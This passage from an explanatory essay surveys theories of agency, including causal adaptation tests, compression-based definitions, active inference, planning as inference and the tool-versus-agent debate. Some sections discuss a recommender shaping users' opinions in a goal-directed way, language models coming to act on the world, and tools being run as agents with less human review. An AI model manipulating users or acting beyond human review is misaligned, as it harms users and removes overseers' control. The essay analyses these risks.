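4. Label an arrow that passes both tests *terminal*. Mark V as a decision and W as a goal (a *utility*), and assign decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows to the same agent.

In the mouse's case, the arrow from slipperiness to the decision rule fails at step 2, because if the cheese came regardless of where the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no reason to take slipping into account. The arrow from the cheese's location passes step 2, because getting the cheese has no downstream effects. It also passes step 3, because the mouse would stop responding to the cheese's location if choosing left or right had no effect on the mouse's position. The algorithms therefore identify the choice as a decision and the cheese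 as its goal, with the mouse's position only a means to it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. Agents must always choose optimally given the mechanisms, and they must break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Separate agents must have separate goals, because the procedure wrongly merges a person and a robot with the same goal into one agent. Finally, only decisions can have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows, which rules out by stipulation that anything but an agent could pass the tests. So the theorem shows that the procedure correctly describes ideal players in a game, but it gives no reason beyond the definition to call everything that passes the tests an agent.

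Kenton and colleagues use a content recommender to show what the tests can add to an ordinary causal diagram. An earlier paper had judged the recommender safe because it would aim for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, and so would have no reason to change them. They reply that this depends on where the model comes from. Suppose developers fit it to past click data, which reflect how users' opinions shifted after earlier recommendations. If people came to respond differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the adaptation test, the recommender is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, which the original diagram did not show.

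### Agents as systems that goals describe well

An older approach is to assess how useful it is to describe something in terms of goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes the *physical stance*, in which one predicts a thing's behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics, from the *intentional stance*, in which one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises it, there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent, only about how well that description fits.

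Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A *device* description gives the probability of each output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over device descriptions, and M_g the same average over agent descriptions. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

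P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Because more probable data have a shorter code, the more probable kind of description is the one that compresses the behaviour better.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle, which makes 24 possible situations. The agent descriptions headed for one of the balloons, with some wrong moves. Converted to bits, the results were:

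| Behaviour | Length as a device | Length as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns toward another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The 10-bit difference in the second row makes an agent more than 900 times as probable as a device. In the fourth row, the agent descriptions allow the goal to change partway. If the goal has to stay fixed, they need 133 bits, and the triangle looks more like a device. Neither kind of description explains the random moves, since a code that treats all four directions as equally likely would need only 200 bits.

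Orseau and colleagues also discuss some of Dennett's examples. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is a much clearer agent. It only reacts to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

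The comparison depends on how one measures length. Under Kolmogorov complexity, a device description can include a program that works out the best action for a given goal, so it is longer than the agent description by at most the length of that program. That length is fixed, so it matters little once the behaviour is long and complicated. Orseau and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for computing time, which would be large for such a device description.

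### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. Suppose a rock is the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water, but it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe, whereas a plumber would look for a bigger plug. By the adaptation test, the plumber is an agent and the rock is not, while an account based on actual behaviour might count both.

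The rock can also be described briefly without calling it an agent ("it stays where it is"), so a better example is a randomly generated list of a hundred moves that happens to follow the shortest route through a maze. A description of the list as a device is about as long as the list itself, whereas "it is heading for the exit" is short. Compression therefore favours calling the list an agent, even though it would lead to the same spot if someone moved the exit.

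Both a goal and a coincidence can fit the same record of behaviour, just as several causal models fit the table of the two coins. The adaptation test concerns what the system would do after an intervention. If the record included trials with the exit in different places, the goal would predict the list's moves badly, and the list would not count as an agent under either approach.

Another objection from Kenton and colleagues concerns very simple choices. The mouse's policy is a single bit, left or right, so describing it in terms of a goal can't make the description any shorter. But the bit still changes when the cheese moves, so the adaptation test can identify the mouse as an agent.

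### Thermostats and frozen policies

If someone replaces a heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the machine on when the room is cold, making the room even colder. By the adaptation test, a thermostat on its own is therefore not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

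They treat a policy learned by reinforcement learning in the same way. Once training ends and the policy's parameters stop changing, it will usually keep doing what worked in training, even if its actions come to have different effects. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy. They disagree with Orseau and colleagues about cases like AlphaGo's policy network. If the rules of Go changed so that the smaller territory won, the frozen network would still play for the larger one.

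Counting a thing and its history as one agent may seem odd. One reader objected to the paper *Discovering Agents*, in comments on the forum post of the same name that introduced it, that most people think of agents as physical systems. Another asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that evolution would have produced a different reflex in a different sort of world. The reflex therefore gets its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. This seems right about where the reason for the behaviour lies, and it also means that whether something counts as an agent can depend on how far back in its history one looks.

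A frozen language model that adapts within one conversation is harder to classify. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal definition but allow for degrees. In their classification, a thermostat does not adapt. A language model has *contextual* adaptation, because it adjusts to the conversation without changing its parameters. A robotic gripper that updates its parameters after successes and failures has *parametric* adaptation. Humans have *reflective* adaptation, because they can abandon a strategy when it stops working.

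They also require an agent to represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and credit language models only with correlations between prompts and responses. That rating fits a model trained purely to predict text better than one trained on the results of its own actions. (Whether adapting well requires a causal model is a separate question, on which there are theorems.)

Suppose a frozen language model plays the mouse's game in text, with its earlier trials recorded in the prompt, and switches to the left after a run of misses. If a policy is a rule covering the whole history, as in the minimal definition of an agent, the model's policy has not changed, and neither has the mouse's if the mouse learns from its trials in a fixed way. If "policy" instead means what the player does on a given trial, both policies changed when the cheese moved. So a system can adapt even with frozen parameters,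 as long as evidence of the new consequences reaches it and changes its choices within the period in question. A thermostat attached to the cooling machine receives such evidence, since the room gets colder, but it keeps the machine on.

### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgment about agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. In each case, they argue, the answer depends on a further choice:

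- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action.** Whether an action originates in a system depends on which variables the causal model includes.
- **Goal.** Every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°. A reward that is always zero fits any behaviour at all, because every action is then equally good.
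- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

They call a set of such choices a *reference frame* and describe the choices as arbitrary. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

Kenton and colleagues accept part of this. They give the example of a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that results, and whether its readings are correct. Their procedure gives different answers when the modeller leaves a variable out:

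| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correct readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These answers are consistent. In the first row, the thermometer's mechanism is how a blueprint becomes a thermometer. In the second, it is which thermometer gets built, including the designer's choice. The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. For example, one common type of learning program has an "actor" that chooses actions based on estimates from a "critic", which is trained to predict rewards accurately. A detailed model of this program contains two agents, but a coarser model contains one.

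*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of one's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes instead that agency arises only in systems capable of the highest of three classes of information processing. But this proposal concerns systems that take in information from outside, so it also requires someone to decide where a system ends.

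An answer that depends on a frame can still be right or wrong. A train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train, but each measurement has a right answer. Similarly, once a modeller has chosen the variables and the time allowed for adapting, experiments determine which variables are decisions. They also narrow the choice of goals. For example, the broken thermostat does not have the goal of keeping the room at 20°, because its output would be the same whatever effect it had on the room. Abel and colleagues are right that one has to choose a frame, but "arbitrary" overstates how much is then left to choose.

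### Empowerment and plasticity

Largely the same researchers have proposed a way to measure the two directions of influence between an agent and its environment, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. *Empowerment* is how much a system's actions can influence what it later observes. *Plasticity* is how much its observations influence its later actions. Both build on the *directed information* from one sequence to another:

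I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁).

At each step i, this measure counts the bits that the Xs so far provide about the next Y, beyond what the earlier Ys already provide. Empowerment is its largest value over the policies available to the system, with actions as the Xs and observations as the Ys. Plasticity is its largest value over a set of environments, with observations as the Xs and actions as the Ys. A machine that always gives the same output has zero plasticity.

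Because agent and environment are formally symmetric, an agent's plasticity in a given environment equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, each one's actions are the other's observations. Giving Alice more chips lets her make more kinds of bets, which raises both her empowerment and Bob's plasticity, or how much she can influence him.

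The paper also proves a trade-off between the two quantities. Over the same stretch of time, their sum cannot exceed a limit set by the length of the stretch and the number of possible actions and observations. It gives the example of a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a random process controls the light, so the mouse receives as much new information as possible. In the room at the other end, the lever fully controls the light, and the mouse learns nothing about the random process. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and receives some new information.

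The paper speculates that a system is an agent if and only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. This would include many things that fail the adaptation test. A thermostat that occasionally misfires at random qualifies if the weather makes the room's temperature partly unpredictable, because the temperature and the switching then each help to predict the other beyond what the other's own past reveals. The room qualifies as well, because its empowerment is the thermostat's plasticity and its plasticity is the thermostat's empowerment. The criterion can therefore never identify only one side of an interaction as the agent, which suggests that it is at most a necessary condition. The adaptation test does separate the two, because designers would build a different thermostat if rooms worked differently, while the room's physics would stay the same if thermostats worked differently.

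The criterion can also exclude too much. In a fully deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity, because its own past actions already determine everything it observes. A person finding her way through an unchanging maze would therefore not count as an agent. According to the paper, such an environment could not have turned out differently, so it gives the agent nothing to respond to. The paper adds that a measure based on internal states, such as a limited memory, would avoid this result. By symmetry, a thermostat that always follows one exact rule has zero empowerment, because past temperatures already determine its switching, so the criterion excludes it even though it heats the room.

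Another variant measures the influence of observations on the choice of policy rather than on single actions. This comes closer to the causal definition, since a thermostat with only one policy would score zero. The paper also describes the environments as results of interventions on a baseline environment, such as switching a learner from one video game to another. The measure still counts any change of policy, including changes for the worse, whereas Kenton and colleagues look for changes that serve a goal.

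### Adaptation by degrees

The causal definition can handle many hard cases if it allows for degrees of agency. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, uses Dennett's scale, which distinguishes agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may adapt to cold by growing thicker fur over many generations, whereas a person puts on a coat. The paper places language models on the highest level, learning from others, because people can teach them things in a prompt.

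One proposal is to measure how quickly a system adapts after an intervention, and how well it then performs compared with the best it could have done. One can also record which changes in the environment it copes with and which changes of goal it can follow. On this approach, the thermostat need not be classified once and for all as an agent or not. It does not adapt over a winter, but it may adapt over the years in which its manufacturer redesigns it.

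A more practical objection is that the test requires someone to decide in advance what counts as a policy. A reader raised this in the forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, and a co-author replied that repeated interactions provide a natural division, with ordinary variables belonging to a single round and mechanisms governing every round. This works for the mouse but less well for people. As someone pointed out in another comment, people may change their whole approach partway through a round after one surprising event, and their opponents may plan for that.

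The interventions can also be impossible to carry out. Developers can retrain a small program in a changed simulation, but nobody can rerun human evolution in a world where reflexes have different effects. In such cases, deciding whether a system is an agent depends on a theory of how the process works. The same author conceded that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in one's surroundings, and said the definition is valuable mainly because one could run the experiment in principle.

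The author also suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without relying on the process that made them. A thermostat does not qualify, but a person does, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A frozen language model would qualify to the extent that it can detect new consequences of its actions during a conversation and change its choices to suit them.

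## The view that explaining and acting are one process

The causal and adaptive views both treat acting as something more than explaining. According to *active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed to explain the brain, the two are one process. A brain has a generative model that predicts its sensory input. When the input differs from the prediction, the brain can reduce the mismatch by revising its beliefs, which is perception, or by changing the world so that the prediction comes true, which is action.

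The best argument for this view starts from survival. An organism can live only in a narrow range of conditions, so it has to keep its sensations within the range typical for its kind. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a fish, which is normally surrounded by water and cannot live long out of it. A fish on a riverbank may correctly infer where it is, but to survive it still has to get back into the water. Perception and action both help to keep its sensations typical, and the theory can explain why the fish moves without adding a separate reward.

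Active inference distinguishes the agent's generative model from the *generative process*, which produces the data. Perception changes the agent's beliefs about the process, and action changes the process itself. The model need not be a copy of the process. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), the two can have quite different forms in simulations.

### Free energy in a cold room

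The *surprisal* of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the generative model gives to o. Apart from the choice of unit, this is the length of the observation's code under the model, and it has little to do with feeling surprised. Surprisal is often hard to calculate, because p(o) is a sum over every hidden state of the world that could have produced o. Friston's proposal is that brains minimise a substitute, *variational free energy*, which *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) writes as

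F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s, o)] = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

Here s is the hidden state, q(s) is the agent's current beliefs about it, and E_q is an average over those beliefs. The KL term is the divergence between the agent's beliefs and the ones Bayes' rule would give. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprisal. Perception changes q, which can reduce the divergence but not the surprisal. The agent can reduce the surprisal only by learning a different model or by acting to get a different observation.

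Suppose a system expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with variance 1, and its thermometer reads 15, also with variance 1. Leaving out constants, the free energy of a best guess μ is

½(15 − μ)² + ½(20 − μ)².

If the system's estimate μ stays at 20 degrees, this comes to 12.5. The lowest value the system can reach by changing μ alone is 6.25, at μ = 17.5, halfway between the expectation and the reading. Perception has then removed all of the divergence, leaving only surprisal. If the system turns on a heater until the thermometer reads 20, the remaining 6.25 disappears.

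How much is left for action depends on how firmly the system holds its expectation. Dividing the squared distance from 20 by the variance of the expectation gives these results:

| Variance of the expectation | Best guess | Mismatch before perception | Mismatch after perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.05° | 12.5 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 17.5° | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.01 | 19.95° | 12.5 | 12.38 |

A system with a loose expectation can explain away nearly all of the mismatch by accepting that the room is cold, but as the expectation tightens, heating the room becomes almost the only way to reduce the mismatch. On this view, explaining and acting differ in degree, and changing a single number in the model can move a system from one to the other.

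Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent of this kind on a line where the temperature varies with position. The agent starts at 20 degrees but expects 4. While it cannot move, its estimate of the temperature settles between the two. Once it can move, it travels to where the temperature is 4 degrees, and its estimate, reading and expectation agree.

For this to work, the agent needed a built-in *inverse model*, which specifies how its movements change the temperature it senses. In the cold room, a higher reading would lower the system's free energy, but free energy doesn't specify that the heater produces one. That is knowledge about the effect of an intervention, of the form P(o | do(a)), and it has to be built in or learned. A system with a fixed inverse model would fail the adaptation test, as the thermostat did, but one that learned the effects of its actions could pass.

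### Expected free energy

An agent that plans ahead has to compare courses of action whose results it has not yet observed. For this purpose, Friston and colleagues introduced *expected free energy* in 2015. For a policy π and a single future step, the version in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) is approximately

G(π) = −E[ln P̃(o)] − E[KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)]].

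Q stands for what the agent predicts if it follows policy π, and P̃ is a distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers. The P̃ term is low if the policy tends to lead to those outcomes. The KL term is the expected *information gain*, which is how much the agent expects the next observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. The agent favours the policy with the lowest G, so it seeks both preferred outcomes and information.

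For example, suppose an agent's preferences give warmth a probability of 0.8 and cold 0.2. Its old heater works on 80% of days. It also has a new heater, which either always works or never does, and it considers both equally likely. In bits, the figures are:

| Heater | Chance of warmth | Cost from preferences | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| New, untested | 50% | 1.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
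| New, known to work | 100% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| New, known not to work | 0% | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |

The agent tries the new heater, even though the old one is more likely to warm the room that day. Afterwards it has nothing more to learn, so it keeps the new heater if it works and otherwise goes back to the old one. A planner whose only goal was warmth would also try the new heater at the start of a long winter, because it could use the result later. But the agent that minimises G would try it even on its last day in the house. In active inference, information is valuable in itself, whereas in ordinary planning it is valuable only if it can improve later actions.

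Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, tested what the information-seeking terms add. In a T-shaped maze, one of two arms holds a reward, and a detour leads to a cue that reveals which. Over 200 runs, an agent with these terms took the detour every time and always reached the reward. Two versions without them never took it and succeeded in 48% and 52% of runs, no better than guessing. This shows that the terms are sufficient to produce the detour, but not that an agent needs them. A planner that accounted for its ability to act on the cue would calculate that the detour raises its chance of success from one half to certainty, and would take it for the reward alone.

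In a harder game, the agent saw only the nine squares around it and had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 89% of runs both with the information-seeking terms and with a planning method that lacked them. Nuijten and colleagues explain that the agent comes across the key and the door as it moves around, so it has little need to seek information.

*Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) found that the term meant to encourage exploration can discourage it, depending on how one defines the distributions. One of its agents chose the action "down" almost exclusively and performed badly.

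It matters to the unifying view whether expected free energy is the same quantity that governs perception. Nuijten and colleagues prove that one can obtain it by minimising an ordinary variational free energy, plus a cost for changing beliefs. To do so, they add to the generative model a distribution for the agent's preferences and three further terms they call *epistemic priors*. One of these makes a plan more probable the more varied the states it might lead to. None of these additions describes how the world produces observations. So a single quantity can govern both explaining and acting, but only if the theorist writes the aims of the action into the model.

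### Planning as inference

Active inference belongs to a family of methods called *planning as inference*. These methods assume that a goal has already been achieved and infer which actions probably led to it, whereas an ordinary planner looks for the action that would best achieve the goal. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes Millidge and colleagues on this reversal. The card player that sampled its moves on the assumption that it would win was planning this way.

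Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard method. It adds a yes-or-no variable to each step of the generative model, which stands for whether the step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. (Subtracting a constant from all the rewards keeps this from exceeding 1.) Conditioning on "yes" at every step gives each possible course of events a probability proportional to

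(its probability under the model) × exp(its total reward).

One then reads off the actions. If the effect of every action is certain, the course of action with the highest reward is the most probable, and the method works well.

The method is too optimistic when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose a sure option pays 1, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's mean payoff is only 0.5, but an agent that conditions on a payoff of 10 will always choose the gamble, because the sure option never pays 10.

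Using exp(r) hardly helps. The sure option gets a weight of e¹, or 2.7, and the gamble gets 0.05 × e¹⁰ + 0.95 × e⁰, or about 1,102. If the two options start out equally likely, the agent takes the gamble 99.8% of the time. Conditioning on success changes both the choice of action and the inferred odds of the gamble. Given the gamble and a "yes", the inferred probability of winning is 99.9%, but the real probability is 5%. Levine says the method assumes the agent has some control over the dynamics of its environment.

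His repair is to hold the dynamics at their real probabilities and let inference change only the policy. The agent then maximises the sum over time steps of

E[reward] + E[entropy of the policy],

where entropy measures how varied the agent's choices are. The gamble is now worth its mean payoff:

| Method | Value of sure option | Value of gamble | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on "yes" | 1 | 7.0 | 99.8% |
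| Hold the dynamics fixed | 1 | 0.5 | 38% |

The values in the first row are the logarithms of the weights. The agent still gambles 38% of the time because of the entropy term, which matters less as the stakes rise. Multiplying every payoff by 10 reduces the agent's rate of gambling to 0.7%, but makes the unrepaired agent even more certain to gamble.

Levine shows that the repair is itself a form of approximate inference, in which one looks for the distribution closest to the optimistic one among those that leave the dynamics alone. This keeps planning within probability theory. But someone has to specify which parts of the model the agent controls, and this is the distinction on which the causal view insists. Success should influence what the agent does without influencing its beliefs about luck. (Self-delusion is a similar mistake about the agent's own choice.)

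Other repairs make the same distinction in different ways. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) attributes the difference between planning and several standard kinds of inference to chance in the dynamics, without which they would all find equally good plans. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the optimality variables and infers which policy to follow, weighting each by a function of its expected return, so a lucky outcome counts in a policy's favour only in proportion to its probability. Expected free energy also avoids the optimism, because it averages over outcomes using the probabilities the agent predicts under each policy.

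Another difficulty is that expected free energy traditionally scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose an action leads by chance to one of two places, and each requires a different next move to reach the goal. Every fixed sequence fails half the time, so the first action scores poorly, even though an agent that chose its next move after seeing where it ended up would always succeed. Nuijten and colleagues tested this in another maze, which had chance movements and a safe exit with a small reward. An agent that scored fixed sequences visited the cue in 66% of runs, whereas two agents that planned how to respond to what they observed always visited it.

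### The dark-room problem

It seems that an agent that aims only to minimise prediction error should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because it could predict darkness and silence without ever being wrong. People and animals do not live like this, so critics conclude that something besides prediction must motivate them.

One reply is that a hungry animal in a dark room does have prediction errors, because it has evolved to expect a full stomach and a body temperature of around 37 degrees, and it can meet these expectations only by going out to eat. The expectations must resist revision, like the tight expectation in the cold room, or the animal would learn to expect hunger and stay put.

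This answers the original problem, but it requires the agent's beliefs to be systematically wrong. In the cold room, 17.5 degrees is a sensible estimate if the system has reason to think that the room is usually at 20. If 20 is merely the temperature that suits the system, the thermometer is its only evidence, and its estimate of 17.5 is too high.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe another problem, from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose an agent drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To drive action, this prediction has to survive long periods of thirst without water, which would otherwise count as evidence against it. But if the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it should drop the prediction at once. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would then need one for every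 other reason not to drink, and it is hard to believe that animals come equipped with such a list. It is much simpler to say that the agent no longer wants the water.

A different reply uses expected free energy. An agent with ordinary preferences scores a dark room poorly because the room has no food and, once explored, offers no more information. The agent also doesn't need to hold a false belief about the present. It can believe that it is hungry, prefer to be full, and choose a policy that it expects will make it full.

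### Preferences as predictions

A critic could object that this reply brings desires into the theory by calling them predictions. Junker and colleagues examine how programmers build agents that minimise expected free energy. In such an agent, table A contains what the agent expects to observe in each state, and table B contains how its actions change the state. Its preferred outcomes are stored in a separate table, C.

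They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but has only ever seen blue. It updates table A and correctly predicts that it will go on seeing blue, but its preference for red, stored in table C, does not change. The agent's beliefs and desires are therefore separate, as in the *Humean* picture of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume, in which beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

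Defenders of active inference have two replies. The first is that preferences are still beliefs, since C holds a probability distribution over observations and the agent acts as though it expects those observations to occur. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" here means only a probability distribution, and what matters is how the agent uses it. A distribution that serves as the standard for choosing actions and does not change when the evidence goes against it functions as a desire. This seems right, because one can turn any list of utilities u(o) into a "prediction" by making P̃(o) proportional to exp(u(o)), and the utilities are still there.

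The other reply is that the separate table of preferences is optional. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) points to a formulation in which the preference distribution is the agent's predictive model, averaged over its possible actions. The agent then acts to bring about what is typical for it. This is closer to the original idea, but it raises the question of what happens as the agent learns.

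Sajid and colleagues let an agent learn its preferences from how often it observed each outcome. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a visitor in an Italian village who orders dishes at random, notices that she has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that she must like it, and orders it for the rest of her life. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek obstacles.

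Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory cannot both have only one kind of mental state and explain everything that agents do. In the cold room, if 20 degrees is an ordinary part of the generative model, the system will learn to expect 15 after enough days at that temperature, and it will have no reason to turn on the heater. It remains an agent only if something prevents the evidence from changing the 20. Active inference does show that the same mathematics can describe belief and action, and that an agent can weigh information against other aims on a single scale. But an agent still has some numbers that it revises to match the world and others that it tries to make the world match by acting.

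### Language models and the missing loop

The forum post *The two conceptions of active inference* points out that "active inference" names both a design for an intelligent system and a theory of what agents are. Developers do not build language models to this design, but several researchers have used the theory to ask how far a language model is from being an agent.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models already have most of what the theory requires. Training corresponds to perception, since the model receives text and adjusts its parameters to reduce its prediction error. Its outputs correspond to actions, since they affect the text that people later write. People publish them on web pages, carry out plans they contain, feed them into other software and pick up ideas from them. The models mostly lack a way to perceive these effects. In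 2023, developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the training data contained little record of what earlier models had done in use.

Kulveit and colleagues expected this gap to close in three ways, from the loosest connection to the tightest:

1. Text that a model has written ends up in the training data of its successor.
2. Developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users.
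3. A model learns continuously from its outputs and users' responses.

Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person whose only sensory input is dozens of security cameras. Knowing her hair colour would help her find herself on the screens, but waving a hand would be quicker. In the same way, a model that could observe the results of its outputs should learn to recognise itself. At present, a model's outputs join its inputs without any mark of where they came from. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences.

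They also predict that a closed loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended it. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a forum post based on many of the same ideas, suggests how this could happen. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula, and people repeat the explanation in articles. The next round of training will then strengthen whatever computation produced the explanation, because that computation now helps predict the articles. The post stresses that this can happen without the model wanting anything. Its claim that such models "tend to escape" pure prediction is a conjecture, and it depends on what happens when forecasts change their own outcomes, which a separate literature studies.

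Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, see a deeper difference. Living things learn their generative models while controlling the interactions that keep them alive, so their models have to capture the sensory consequences of their own actions. They can also test their models by intervening in the world. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this is essential for genuine understanding, and that generative AI, whose models are passive, lacks it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree and may mostly disappear as the loop between actions and observations tightens.

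The two sides agree that feedback from action matters but disagree about whether it can come after learning to predict. A person learns to predict and act at the same time, whereas a language model learns to predict from records other people made and may later get feedback on its own actions. Active inference does not settle whether the order makes a lasting difference, because the formula for free energy is the same either way.

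### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that brains and language-model agents acquire prediction and control in opposite orders. Control came first in evolution. The bacterium *E. coli* steers toward favourable chemicals without a nervous system, and fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep an animal upright and breathing. Newer parts of the brain adjust these older controllers without replacing them. They help control the animal by predicting what its actions will do.

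Developers build language-model agents by adding control to a predictor trained on text. In a typical agent, ordinary software writes a prompt containing the user's goal, the available tools and the results so far. The model responds with text that specifies an action, such as a web search. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until a stopping condition is met. Much of the control therefore lies outside the model, in rules about which tools it may use, what it remembers, how it recovers from errors and when it has finished. The paper calls the boundary between the model and this software the *Cartesian cut*, after Descartes' division between mind and body.

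The arrangement works because people wrote the training text while pursuing their own goals, so the text records plans, procedures and corrections that an agent would otherwise have to discover by trial and error. Keeping the model separate from the software also lets developers log each action and restrict what the agent can do. But the model and the software can communicate only through text or a similar code, and small changes in the format can alter the agent's behaviour. A model trained only on records may also misjudge what its own actions will achieve, as the transformer in the padlock game did.

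These agents pose a problem for the unifying view as a general account of agency. The model learned by reducing prediction error, but the software that turns its text into actions does not minimise free energy or anything else. The combination still pursues goals and responds to results. Explaining and acting may be one process in a brain, but engineers can evidently also build them separately and connect them.

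The division between explaining and acting is also weakening. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, and the models learn when to stop, which tool to choose and how to recover from a mistake. This closes part of the loop that Kulveit and colleagues found missing, but it does not confirm their prediction that reducing prediction error would be enough to make a model act on the world, because these models are trained with rewards for success. It also makes oversight harder. Developers can read and change a stopping rule in the software, but a learned habit of stopping is part of the model's parameters, so they have to test for it.

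## The view that a predictor can explain the world without being an agent

Defenders of non-agentic predictors want to keep goals out of a model's parameters. They hold that a model can predict agents and the effects of actions without choosing its predictions for the effects they would have. For example, a weather model might correctly predict that a storm warning would empty the beaches, but its storm forecast would be the same whether or not anyone wanted the beaches empty.

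The most complete version of this view is Scientist AI, a design from a team led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at the nonprofit LawZero. Many of the same questions came up in an older argument about tools and agents.

### Tools and agents

The argument goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 review of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky, who then co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ignore it or change the settings.

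Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. The tool then displays that action and the reasons for it, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its users, because neither of its steps is an instruction to make the quantity large.

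Eliezer Yudkowsky of the institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he called such a system a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". The name fits because Karnofsky's tool does all of an agent's planning and leaves out only the execution. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan they can carry out, the plan may well involve running the tool as an agent, because the tool is their most capable resource. The owner can still refuse to run it that way, but safety then depends on the owner's decision.

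The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools are under two kinds of pressure to become agents, one of which is economic. People would rather be taken to their destination than given good directions. Human review is also slow. If it takes up half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading.

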